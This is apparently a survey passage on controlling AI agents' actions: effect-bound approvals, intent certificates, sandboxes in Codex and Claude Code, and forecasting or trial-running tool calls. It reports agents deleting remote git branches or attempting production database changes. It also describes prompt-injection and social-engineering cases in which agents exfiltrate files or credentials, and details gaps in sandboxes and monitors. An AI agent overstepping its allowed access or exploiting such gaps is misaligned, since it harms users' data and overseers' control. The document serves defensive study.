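Checking permission when a change takes effect can lead to many refusals. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket with approvals for the same version, only one succeeded each time, because its write created a new version and invalidated the other 15 approvals. A longer reservation does not prevent these refusals, and a very short one can expire before the request arrives. In one set-up with 16 workers sharing a single client program, the typical delay was 342 milliseconds, so almost no request completed within a 100-millisecond limit.

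The choice of premises affects how often a change invalidates an approval. If the approval depends on the version of the whole ticket, an unrelated comment can invalidate it. In nine harmless test cases, premises limited to the facts that mattered for the effect allowed every change, while counters for the whole service blocked them all. But narrower premises require someone to decide correctly which facts matter.

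That decision is also the main limit on safety, because a policy that omits a relevant fact allows harmful changes however carefully the service enforces it. If the policy for deleting old logs doesn't cover other users of the storage, the second team still loses its audit records. In one test, grants contained only a counter, not the effect, and services with CommitGate accepted a grant for a different change. Adding the exact effect to the signed grant took 30 lines and fixed the problem.

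Commit-time authorization also depends on accurate information. If an approval service signs a false statement, or the program that looks up current facts returns outdated ones, the check can pass when it should not. Every write must go through the protected service, as complete mediation requires, because an agent with a database password could otherwise bypass the check.

The perfect results for protected services need careful interpretation for the same reason. In the five-model study, the service and the program that judged its decisions applied the same rule, so an unauthorized write was impossible by construction. The results show that the software applied its policy correctly, even when the approval changed at an awkward moment. They don't show that the policy covered everything the owner cared about. The computer-checked proof likewise covers a model of the system, not the working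 Python code. Santos-Grueiro notes that a rival paper reports 44.5% invalid changes for its own reconstruction of the method. The reconstruction used a different policy and service, so the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate itself, but it suggests that results depend heavily on the policy.

### Showing the approver the effect itself

A service can enforce the exact effect that a person approved, but the person must have seen that effect. In many products, the agent writes the description in the approval prompt. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval applies to exactly the action that runs. They compare this with European payment rules, under which a confirmation code is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

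Their test system, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description of the effect, including every argument and recipient, and calculates a fingerprint of it.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from this description. The agent cannot change the card.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint.
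5. The gateway carries out the stored description once and refuses if the agent now submits different arguments.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent, which has been compromised, adds an outside recipient without mentioning it. Kodathala and colleagues gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description, but all refused when they read the gateway's card, which listed both recipients. Across 23 harmful requests, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card.

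The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails contained placeholder text that the models took for a mistake. Without those cases, the rate would be about 2%.

The gateway can show the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted, or leave it out. This choice made almost no difference for the 15 models, because they relied on the card when they had it. But in a simulation of an approver who believes whatever the agent writes, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the explanation on the card and 5% without it. Leaving the explanation out is the safer default, because it protects the most trusting readers and has little downside.

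In ASU's tests, tying the approval to the effect stopped every attempt to change an action after approval. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted display on the agent's own computer, but none of the tests involved a compromised display. Even with limits on the number of prompts, simulated approvers gave in to repeated requests in roughly half of the trials.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that use a web browser. The browser builds the card from the action it is about to carry out, displays it outside the agent's reach and refuses by default. Before acting, it checks that the action still matches the card, in case the page has changed.

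#### What people do with better information

*Approve What, Exactly?* includes no human approvers, but in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 requests. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. An approval card showing the correct tool, file and recipient would not reveal where the file's contents came from.

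Each group of 20 people used a different prompt. The fullest prompt stated the combined consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. A separate monitor supplied the facts from its own records, so the statement did not depend on the agent's account.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
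| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information probably helped, although people took longer and refused slightly more harmless requests. It is less certain that the consequence statement worked better than the log. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two prompts did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

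Half the requests in the study were unsafe. People who see a dangerous request once a month may read less carefully, so even the 24% could be optimistic for everyday work. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions without asking anyone. With one small model, this cut runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. People are then needed mainly where the monitor lacks evidence, provided the prompt shows what is missing.

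### Limits taken from the user's request

A system can also show fewer approval prompts by working out permissions from the user's request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that converts each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived list of permitted kinds of action and their limits. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate permits reading and summarizing those records. Even if the agent's account has the right to export them, a gateway hides the export tool and refuses direct calls to it. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway refuses an entry of 2,350.

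Only the user's own message can grant permission, so an instruction in an attachment cannot add an export to the certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user selects, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and another after the user has chosen a record.

The certificate can only narrow what the organization's fixed policy allows, so the agent cannot exceed that policy even if a language model misreads the request, as long as every call goes through the gateway. Guaranteeing that the agent stays within what the user asked for also requires an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of each call's effects. A certificate that is too broad lets through actions that the organization permits but the user did not request.

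That was the weak point in tests with real models. No unsafe action ran to completion, but in 9–27% of the trials that should have ended in refusal, the gateway accepted an improper request as a draft for later review. A reviewer still has to check those drafts and depends on an accurate display to do so. In a reanalysis of the saved runs, stricter processing of the certificates removed all the improper drafts but also much of the useful work.

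*RATION* (2026) combines constraints from the request with limits learned from similar past tasks, such as which tools the agent may use and how many changes it may make. This could catch an agent that makes hundreds of unexpected changes, but an unusual legitimate task might look the same. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes DRIFT, which predicts a sequence of calls and can revise it during the task, and Progent, which requires approval before broadening its policy. Task Shield checks whether a call contributes to the user's task, but a call that does so may still not be permitted. For example, copying a colleague on a confidential report may be useful but forbidden.

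The permissions an agent needs also depend on the plan it chooses. Suppose it can produce a report either from approved records on the user's computer or by sending a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. If it chose the second plan, a system that grants exactly what the chosen plan needs would give the agent access to all the extra data. Zhou and Zhang propose first looking for an adequate plan that fits the permissions already granted, and asking for more only if there is none.

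Surapani and colleagues warn that a request may be ambiguous and that someone who manipulates the prompt can broaden the derived limits beyond what the user intended. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems. A fair comparison would count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

Approving each exact effect is more precise than interpreting the request, but it requires someone to read every prompt. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines the two approaches for long tasks. A person or trusted policy service approves a structured contract for the whole task, and the agent may then create smaller goals within it. For example, a contract might let an agent select a new version of a program and direct customers to it, but only after a review. If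 the agent later replaces its goal with "the service responds" and drops the review, a checker rejects the new goal. A second check at the commit point compares each effect with the contract and the current state.

In 96 matched test cases, this system prevented the forbidden outcome in all 48 runs that departed from the task and completed all 48 legitimate ones. A simpler monitor that considered only the order of actions allowed every operation in 11 of the runs that departed from the task, where the problem was outdated facts or the wrong resources. The tests used a small set of actions with precisely defined effects, and the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the system's own connection to the outside world.

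## Sandboxing: limiting what an approved call can reach

A service can check permission for a change only if the change goes through that service. A shell command may start many programs that alter files directly, bypassing any such check. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses those programs can reach. The operating system blocks any attempt to go beyond those limits, regardless of the command's text, so nobody has to list the programs' effects in advance.

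### How the limits work

A program can write to a disk or open a network connection only through the operating system, which can block it. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, a security framework built into macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool. Anthropic says that by default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host's name against lists of permitted and forbidden hosts.

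Every program the command starts inherits these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the same feature in Codex, gives git, package managers and test runners as examples. If `make clean` would delete the user's photographs outside the project, the deletion fails even if nobody has read the Makefile.

The operating system applies the limits at each access, which removes one kind of check-to-use race. Suppose the log-deleting tool runs in a sandbox that lets it write only to `/srv/app`, and the administrator's new link leads to invoices elsewhere on the disk. The tool follows the link, but the deletion fails because the invoices are outside that directory. If the invoices were in `/srv/app/invoices`, the sandbox would let the tool delete them.

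File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read private keys and use the network freely can send the keys to an outside server. An agent that can rewrite system files may be able to give itself the network access it lacks.

A sandbox must also stop a program from getting other software to do its work outside the sandbox. On macOS, one application can control another through messages called Apple Events, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default. It also protects certain files inside the project folder, such as git hooks and Claude Code's own settings, because other software will later run or apply them without a sandbox. Codex has a similar rule. In the Vite case, where `pnpm install` led to a program that sets up git hooks, both sandboxes should therefore block that step. This would stop a malicious hook, but it would also inconvenience developers who wanted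 the hook.

Containers and virtual machines can isolate more than a single command. A container gives programs their own set of files but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both. On claude.ai, the model's code runs in a temporary container on the company's servers and cannot access the user's machine. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects.

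### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The two coding agents use similar mechanisms but have different default settings. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of mid-2026.

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | On | Off |
| Where commands can write | Workspace and temporary folders | Project folder, temporary folder and folders the user adds |
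| Protected files inside that area | All of `.git` and Codex's settings | Git hooks and configuration, shell startup files, Claude Code's settings |
| Network | Off | No host permitted until someone approves it |
| When a command needs more | Codex requests approval | Claude Code requests approval for the host, or the model retries outside the sandbox |

The last four entries for Claude Code apply only after someone turns on the sandbox. Without it, new sessions on most individual and team plans have, since August 2026, relied on the classifier that reviews each action. Codex, by contrast, starts with a fixed boundary. The agent in Zed's code editor has a similar default. It cannot write outside the project or to `.git`, and it cannot make network requests.

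The different treatment of `.git` would matter in the `make clean` example, where the harmful Makefile deletes both the source code and its history. In Codex's default sandbox, the history survives, so the developer can restore everything up to the last commit. Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so the Makefile could still delete most of the history. Under Codex's stricter rule, however, even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox, because it writes to `.git`. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

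Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading less than writing. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user lists them as off limits. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, and Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine if those need to be isolated too. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has configured it to exit instead.

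The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any stored secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI's software then removes the secrets, so scripts the agent runs can't disclose them. In the second phase, the agent works in a container, offline by default.

### When a command needs more access

Codex runs actions inside the sandbox without review. An action that would go outside it needs approval from the user or, if the user prefers, from the reviewer model. If the reviewer model crashes or takes too long, the action does not run. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also prevents staff from choosing the mode without a sandbox.

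Claude Code handles network requests differently from other failures. The command waits inside the sandbox while the user decides whether to allow the host, and a plain yes lasts for the rest of the session. In automatic mode, the model instead attaches a list of hosts to the command, and the classifier reviews both together. An approved list applies only to that command and expires when the command ends. This resembles a grant, but it specifies destinations rather than effects.

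If a command fails for another reason, the model may run it again without the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed", unless an existing allow rule matches the command, in which case the retry is approved without a prompt. A developer who added that rule to avoid prompts may therefore have also allowed the command to run without the sandbox's limits. A strict mode turns these retries off.

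Users can also permanently exclude a command from the sandbox. An excluded program runs with the user's full access, and what it does may depend on a project file that the agent can edit. The exclusion then covers more than the program's name suggests, as with `make clean`.

### How people answer the prompts

Most of the published figures on approval habits come from Anthropic, which has used them to justify moving away from prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they do disagree with it when they read what it intends.

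An experiment in the August report gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused a far smaller share of unsafe requests than the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own work was at risk. But this test was closer to ordinary use, because a single dangerous prompt appeared among routine ones.

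Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules permit any use of an interpreter such as Python, and so allow almost anything. Even with the sandbox on, allow rules can approve retrying a command outside it. Automatic mode does not apply the broadest rules.

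Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure accidents, and the benefit to safety depends partly on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The experiment suggests that they might, but even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands, so protection has to come mainly from the sandbox's limits on what a command can reach.

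Technical limits also help when the user has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. The model sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Blocking the outside address or access to the credentials would have stopped the transfer. By default, the sandbox would apply only the network limit, and a deceived employee might approve the address when prompted.

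### Damage inside the permitted folder

*Cordon* includes a case of high-fanout deletion, its term for a single operation that deletes many files. An agent runs a cleanup command that only affects the workspace it may modify, so a sandbox permits every deletion. Cordon applies the changes to a private copy first and abandons the whole batch because the number of deletions exceeds a limit in its policy.

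Limiting how many files a call can delete prevents some damage that limiting which folders it can reach cannot, but it is a rough measure. A limit of 100 would block the deletion of the 412 old logs, even though the user wanted them deleted. A limit of 1,000 would allow it, but would also allow the loss of a small folder that holds the only copy of something important. The other two accidents with the logs would also get past the sandbox, because the audit records and the configuration backups are both in the permitted folder.

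Claude Cowork offers finer control by letting the user connect a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last setting would stop a mass deletion, but a program with write access can usually still replace a file's contents with something useless. The setting would also prevent an agent from doing its job if that job is to free disk space.

In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code*, a review of 14 sandboxes for coding agents, Cohen and Fogel (2026) write that isolation protects the host computer from code running in the sandbox but does not protect the sandbox's own contents from that code. The risk therefore depends on what the user puts inside. Losing the only copy of a company's records is much worse than losing a duplicate of a project.

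### What a permitted connection can do

Similarly, a network rule that allows access to a mail service allows the salary summary as well as the approved message, and a rule that allows access to a code-hosting site allows an agent to delete part of a project as well as read it. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, and another attempted to change the structure of a production database. A sandbox that lets an agent reach such a service for legitimate work would also let these requests through.

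Claude Cowork had a more serious failure of this kind. The product has to contact Anthropic's own service, so the service's address was on the permitted list. An outside researcher showed that hostile text in a file could make the agent upload the user's files to someone else's account on that service. The network filter worked as designed, but it checked only the destination, not the account. Anthropic has since fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

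Anthropic concludes that allowing an address allows every function available there. A short list of allowed hosts is therefore less restrictive than it looks. For example, github.com is a single entry, but it offers both public and private places to put data. By default, Claude Code's proxy cannot distinguish between uses of the same host because it does not read the contents of encrypted connections.

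An experimental option in Claude Code gives a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A script that copies the placeholder elsewhere therefore doesn't expose the key. But the key works normally at the chosen hosts, so the agent can still make any change the account allows there. Stopping a particular change requires the service itself to check permission, as in commit-time authorization.

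A local sandbox also cannot restrict tools that run on remote computers. Codex always requests approval for a call to a connected tool if the tool's description labels the operation as destructive. This works only if the tool's maker has labeled the operation correctly. ChainCaps is limited by the same reliance on declarations.

### What comes out of the sandbox

Work done in a sandbox is useful to the user only if some of it gets out, whether as a corrected program, a report or a sent message. *Cordon* points out that a sandbox doesn't determine which results to accept or which effects to release. Somebody still has to decide, and that decision raises the same questions as the original approval.

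Code that an agent writes in a sandbox often runs later, outside it. An agent may write a script while confined to the project folder with no network connection, but when the developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, it has the developer's full access. The protected settings and hooks cover files known to run automatically, but no list can include every project file that somebody might run.

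Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits inside the project without running the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control. This is reasonable for source code, where a diff shows each changed line. It is less convincing for large generated files, databases or anything the project doesn't track. A person who approves hundreds of changed lines at the end may also read them no more closely than they would have read individual approval prompts.

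### What tighter limits cost

Some ordinary tools don't work inside a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with Docker, the most common container software. Most database clients can't connect, even to a permitted host, because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, git can't use one of its two usual connection methods. The suggested remedy is often to exclude the tool from the sandbox, which gives it full access. A sandbox that is too strict for the work may therefore end up allowing more access than one that permits an extra folder or host from the start. Anthropic recommends adding the folder or host where that is enough, since the command then stays in the sandbox.

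Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability must be configured, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. The temporary container on claude.ai avoids this maintenance and leaves the agent the least to damage, but only because the agent can't use the files on the user's machine.

Anthropic loosened Claude Cowork's originally strict design. The whole agent used to run inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could make an exception for it. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with databases and other programs on the host. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the main program minimal, since the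 model's code is still confined. The MCP servers, however, now have the same access to the user's computer as any other installed program.

Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for it. Companies that tested Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export a log of events afterwards, but that doesn't let them watch an attack as it happens.

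How strict a sandbox should be depends partly on who would approve exceptions to it. A developer can usually read a shell command and judge whether it should run outside the sandbox, but an office worker often can't. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic therefore prefers a fixed boundary that doesn't rely on the user's judgement.

Even a strict boundary may fail, so it makes sense to limit what a sandbox contains as well as what it can reach. Cohen and Fogel report that gaps in isolation have already led to successful attacks on several coding agents in use. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a token with narrower permissions. If that token leaks, it can be revoked without affecting the user's own account.

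## Predicting the effects of a call before it runs

A sandbox limits where a call can do damage, but someone still has to decide whether to allow its effects within those limits. An effect prediction, an advance estimate of what the call will change, would make that decision easier. "Simulation" refers to four different ways of making such a prediction.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot know |
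|---|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | The command and the project's scripts and settings | The kinds of effect to expect | What code outside the project does |
| Dry run | The requested change and the real system's current state | The changes the system plans to make | Later changes, and consequences for other systems |
| Trial on a copy | The command and a copy of the workspace | What the command did in one run | How outside services would respond, and whether another run would differ |
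| Language model's forecast | A description of the situation and the proposed action | A written estimate of the outcome and its risks | What the code really does |

When an agent requests `make clean && make` in the workspace where the Makefile deletes the source code, a program can find the deletion by reading the Makefile. `make` also has a dry-run option, which prints the commands without running them. A trial on a copy of the workspace would reveal the deletion because the copy's source code would be gone. A language model that has only the command would probably predict that it removes old build files, because that is what `make clean` usually does.

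### Forecasts from project files

Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads files such as `package.json`, git hooks and the scripts they refer to, and forecasts which of the six kinds of effect a command will have. Their earlier figures for project metadata came from runs that had already finished. For a fairer test, they finalized the program's rules and its forecasts before running any of the commands.

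Two measures describe the quality of a forecast. Let *F* be the set of effects in the forecast and *E* the set that occurs:

recall = |*F* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|  precision = |*F* ∩ *E*| / |*F*|

Suppose a command starts a process and writes a file. The forecast "process, file, network" includes both real effects, so its recall is 2/2, or 1. Only two of its three predictions are correct, so its precision is 2/3. A forecast of only "process" has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. A forecast with low recall misses real effects, and one with low precision produces needless warnings.

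The first version of the program did poorly on ordinary projects, with a recall of 0.694 and a precision of 0.732 across 12 workflows. Zhang and colleagues used its errors to improve it, then chose 18 workflows from 18 projects that the program had not seen. They expected half to set off further steps. The other half were controls with little or no added risk. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17.

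| | Command alone | With project files |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.770 | 0.926 |
| Average precision | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Workflows with exactly the right effects | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missing from the approval record | 10 | 3 |

The last row compares an effect-bound approval record with one based on the command alone. The effect-bound record includes the forecast and digital fingerprints of the files and rules behind it, and the software locks all of this before anyone decides whether to approve the call. It covered seven more effects, all in workflows that were expected to set off further steps.

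The remaining errors were mild. In three workflows, the forecast missed a file effect, but recall rises to 1 if cache files from the JavaScript runtime Node are excluded. In a fourth, the forecast listed a process effect and an MCP tool effect that didn't occur, which accounts for the entire loss of precision. However, the test covered only 17 workflows, and its six labels don't distinguish harmless effects from serious ones.

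The forecasts were less useful for deciding when to interrupt someone. Zhang and colleagues tested a cautious policy that requested another approval whenever the project files showed further steps, added effects or a warning. It did so in 17 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine controls, which made it almost identical to a policy that always asked. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, the policy made the extra request even though there were no effects beyond those in the command-only record. Zhang and colleagues warn that incomplete forecasts can give false assurance and that too many requests tire people out.

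Reading the files nearly always took less than 0.2 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues also connected the program to Claude Code through a hook, which sent a build command for approval with the program's forecast attached. The test shows that the method can fit into an existing product, but it does not show that people make better decisions with it.

### Dry runs by the system itself

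Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and networks from configuration files. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes a dry run that, by default, reads the current state of the objects Terraform manages, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the changes that would make the two match. The dry run doesn't carry out those changes.

The plan comes from the same software that will make the changes, and it starts from the state of the real system, so it doesn't rely on a model's guess about what the configuration means. But HashiCorp warns that the final effect may differ from an earlier plan if someone else changes the system in the meantime. Users should check the final plan again before applying it. Switching off the step that reads the current state makes planning faster but may make the plan incomplete or wrong.

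HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes two ways to apply changes. By default, the apply command makes a fresh plan and shows it with a confirmation prompt. Alternatively, it can carry out the exact changes in a saved plan. The fresh plan is more current, but it can still become outdated if a person takes an hour to answer the prompt. A saved plan gives a team time to review it, but the system may change during the review. The saved file also needs protection because it stores passwords and other sensitive values as readable text.

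A dry run covers only what its own system will change. If a plan removes a database, Terraform can list the database, but not another team's program that depends on it. An agent that works with ten services may also find that only a few offer a dry run.

### Trials on a copy

CAPER, the approver that Wu and colleagues built, runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the container that holds the agent's workspace, with the network switched off.
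2. It runs the command in the container and records changed files, started processes and attempted connections. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report. On one benchmark, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changed container becomes the workspace. If not, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

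In one task, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues also compared a trial directly with a forecast. They used the 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a harmful tool, along with the safe counterpart of each task. For the forecast, the approver's own model predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to.

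| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and forecast | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and trial report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The forecast reduced harm at least as much as the trial did, and the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But with the forecast, the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless commands, compared with one after a trial. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. A trial report can show that the protected file is still there.

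But a good report doesn't make up for an approver's poor judgement. With a weaker model as the approver, trial reports cut the share of twins that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reports apparently made the weaker model more likely to approve calls in general, without helping it identify the dangerous changes.

On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, compared with 14.8–18.8% with the approvers that worked from text. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command.

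A trial works only for effects that the copy can contain. An agent can try out a deletion on copied files, but a trial that sent the salary summary would disclose it. CAPER therefore blocks the network and reports attempted connections. These reports show where a program tried to connect, but not what the service at the other end would have done. A program may also behave differently at another time or outside the test environment, or it may only prepare a harmful step for later. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to the trials.

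### From emulated tools to live forecasts

Researchers first used language models to predict the effects of tool calls as a way of testing agents. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model writes the results of tool calls, so researchers can look for risky behavior without connecting real tools. Wu and colleagues point out that the emulated effects are the model's predictions and may differ from what the code would do. This matters less in a test, where the aim is to find out how an agent responds to a plausible result.

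*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the simulating model extra material, such as a database of past calls and results, and the resulting sessions are hard to tell apart from real ones. However, a realistic result is not evidence that a particular call will have that effect. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with artificial responses from any tool that would change data. It notes that this method leaves side effects and the behavior of the underlying systems untested.

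A predictive guardrail applies such forecasts to live actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a newer version of Python for a project and upgrades the one the operating system relies on. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but may break other programs later. An ordinary guardrail that considers only the current screen and action would probably allow it.

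SafePred gives a language model the current screen in text form, the proposed action, the user's task, the plan, the safety policies and up to seven recent steps. The model predicts how the action would immediately change the screen and how it would affect the task in the longer term. It also lists any policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives advice, revises its plan and proposes another action.

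The reported share of tasks completed or attempted without breaking a policy rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on 100 desktop tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm benchmark (hostile instructions and the agent's own misbehavior). On WASP, which tests whether hostile text on websites can mislead an agent, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. Task success also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. However, the agent used nearly twice as many tokens on OS-Harm and took about three times as long.

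The evidence that SafePred can foresee long-term risks is weaker. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, and the agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a guardrail. It followed them in all 44 with either SafePred or a general safety prompt, but with the prompt it completed only one task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms. They also found that SafePred made mistakes when the safety policy was unclear.

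### Do the forecasts make agents safer?

End results like these don't reveal whether the forecasts were accurate or whether the agent used them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined those steps separately in November 2026. They compared three arrangements:

- **No forecast.** The agent chooses its actions alone.
- **Optional forecast.** The agent may request a forecast and may ignore it.
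- **Forecast as a gate.** The software checks each eligible action and blocks it if the forecast risk is too high. The agent then has to propose another, which the software checks too.

The two test environments were HarnessAudit, which has digital office work with limits on tools and data, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same model acted as the agent and made the forecasts. The digital columns below show a safety score out of 100, and the household columns show the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the checks confirmed that it did so safely.

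| Model | Digital, none | Digital, optional | Digital, gate | Household, none | Household, optional | Household, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

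The gate improved digital safety for all four models, a less negative result than the paper's title may suggest. But three of the four completed less of their digital work with the gate. GLM's completion score, for example, fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited from the gate. Optional forecasts made little consistent difference in either environment.

With the gate, digital tasks used an average of 850,448 tokens, about 6.31 times the 134,711 used without it. Household tasks used 3.15 times as many tokens with the gate as without it. Much of the increase came from repeated forecasts and the agent's revised proposals.

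#### How far ahead the forecasts work

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' forecasts on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high despite such failures because most actions are safe. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a model that always forecasts "safe" is right 95% of the time and misses every risk.

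The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps. But these systems were least reliable at forecasting several steps ahead, which was supposed to be their main advantage over ordinary guardrails.

#### What corrupted forecasts reveal

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents relied on the forecasts' content by corrupting it. The table shows some of Qwen's results on the digital tasks.

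| Feedback | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial on a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety score was higher with unrelated text than with the normal forecast. The gate could still block risky actions because the researchers replaced the explanation but kept the underlying judgement of whether the action was risky, as they did in four of the five ways they damaged the forecast. The result therefore suggests that much of the safety gain came from the gate and didn't require a useful explanation, not that a nonsense forecast makes an agent safer. The explanation may still help the agent finish its work, since the completion score fell without it.

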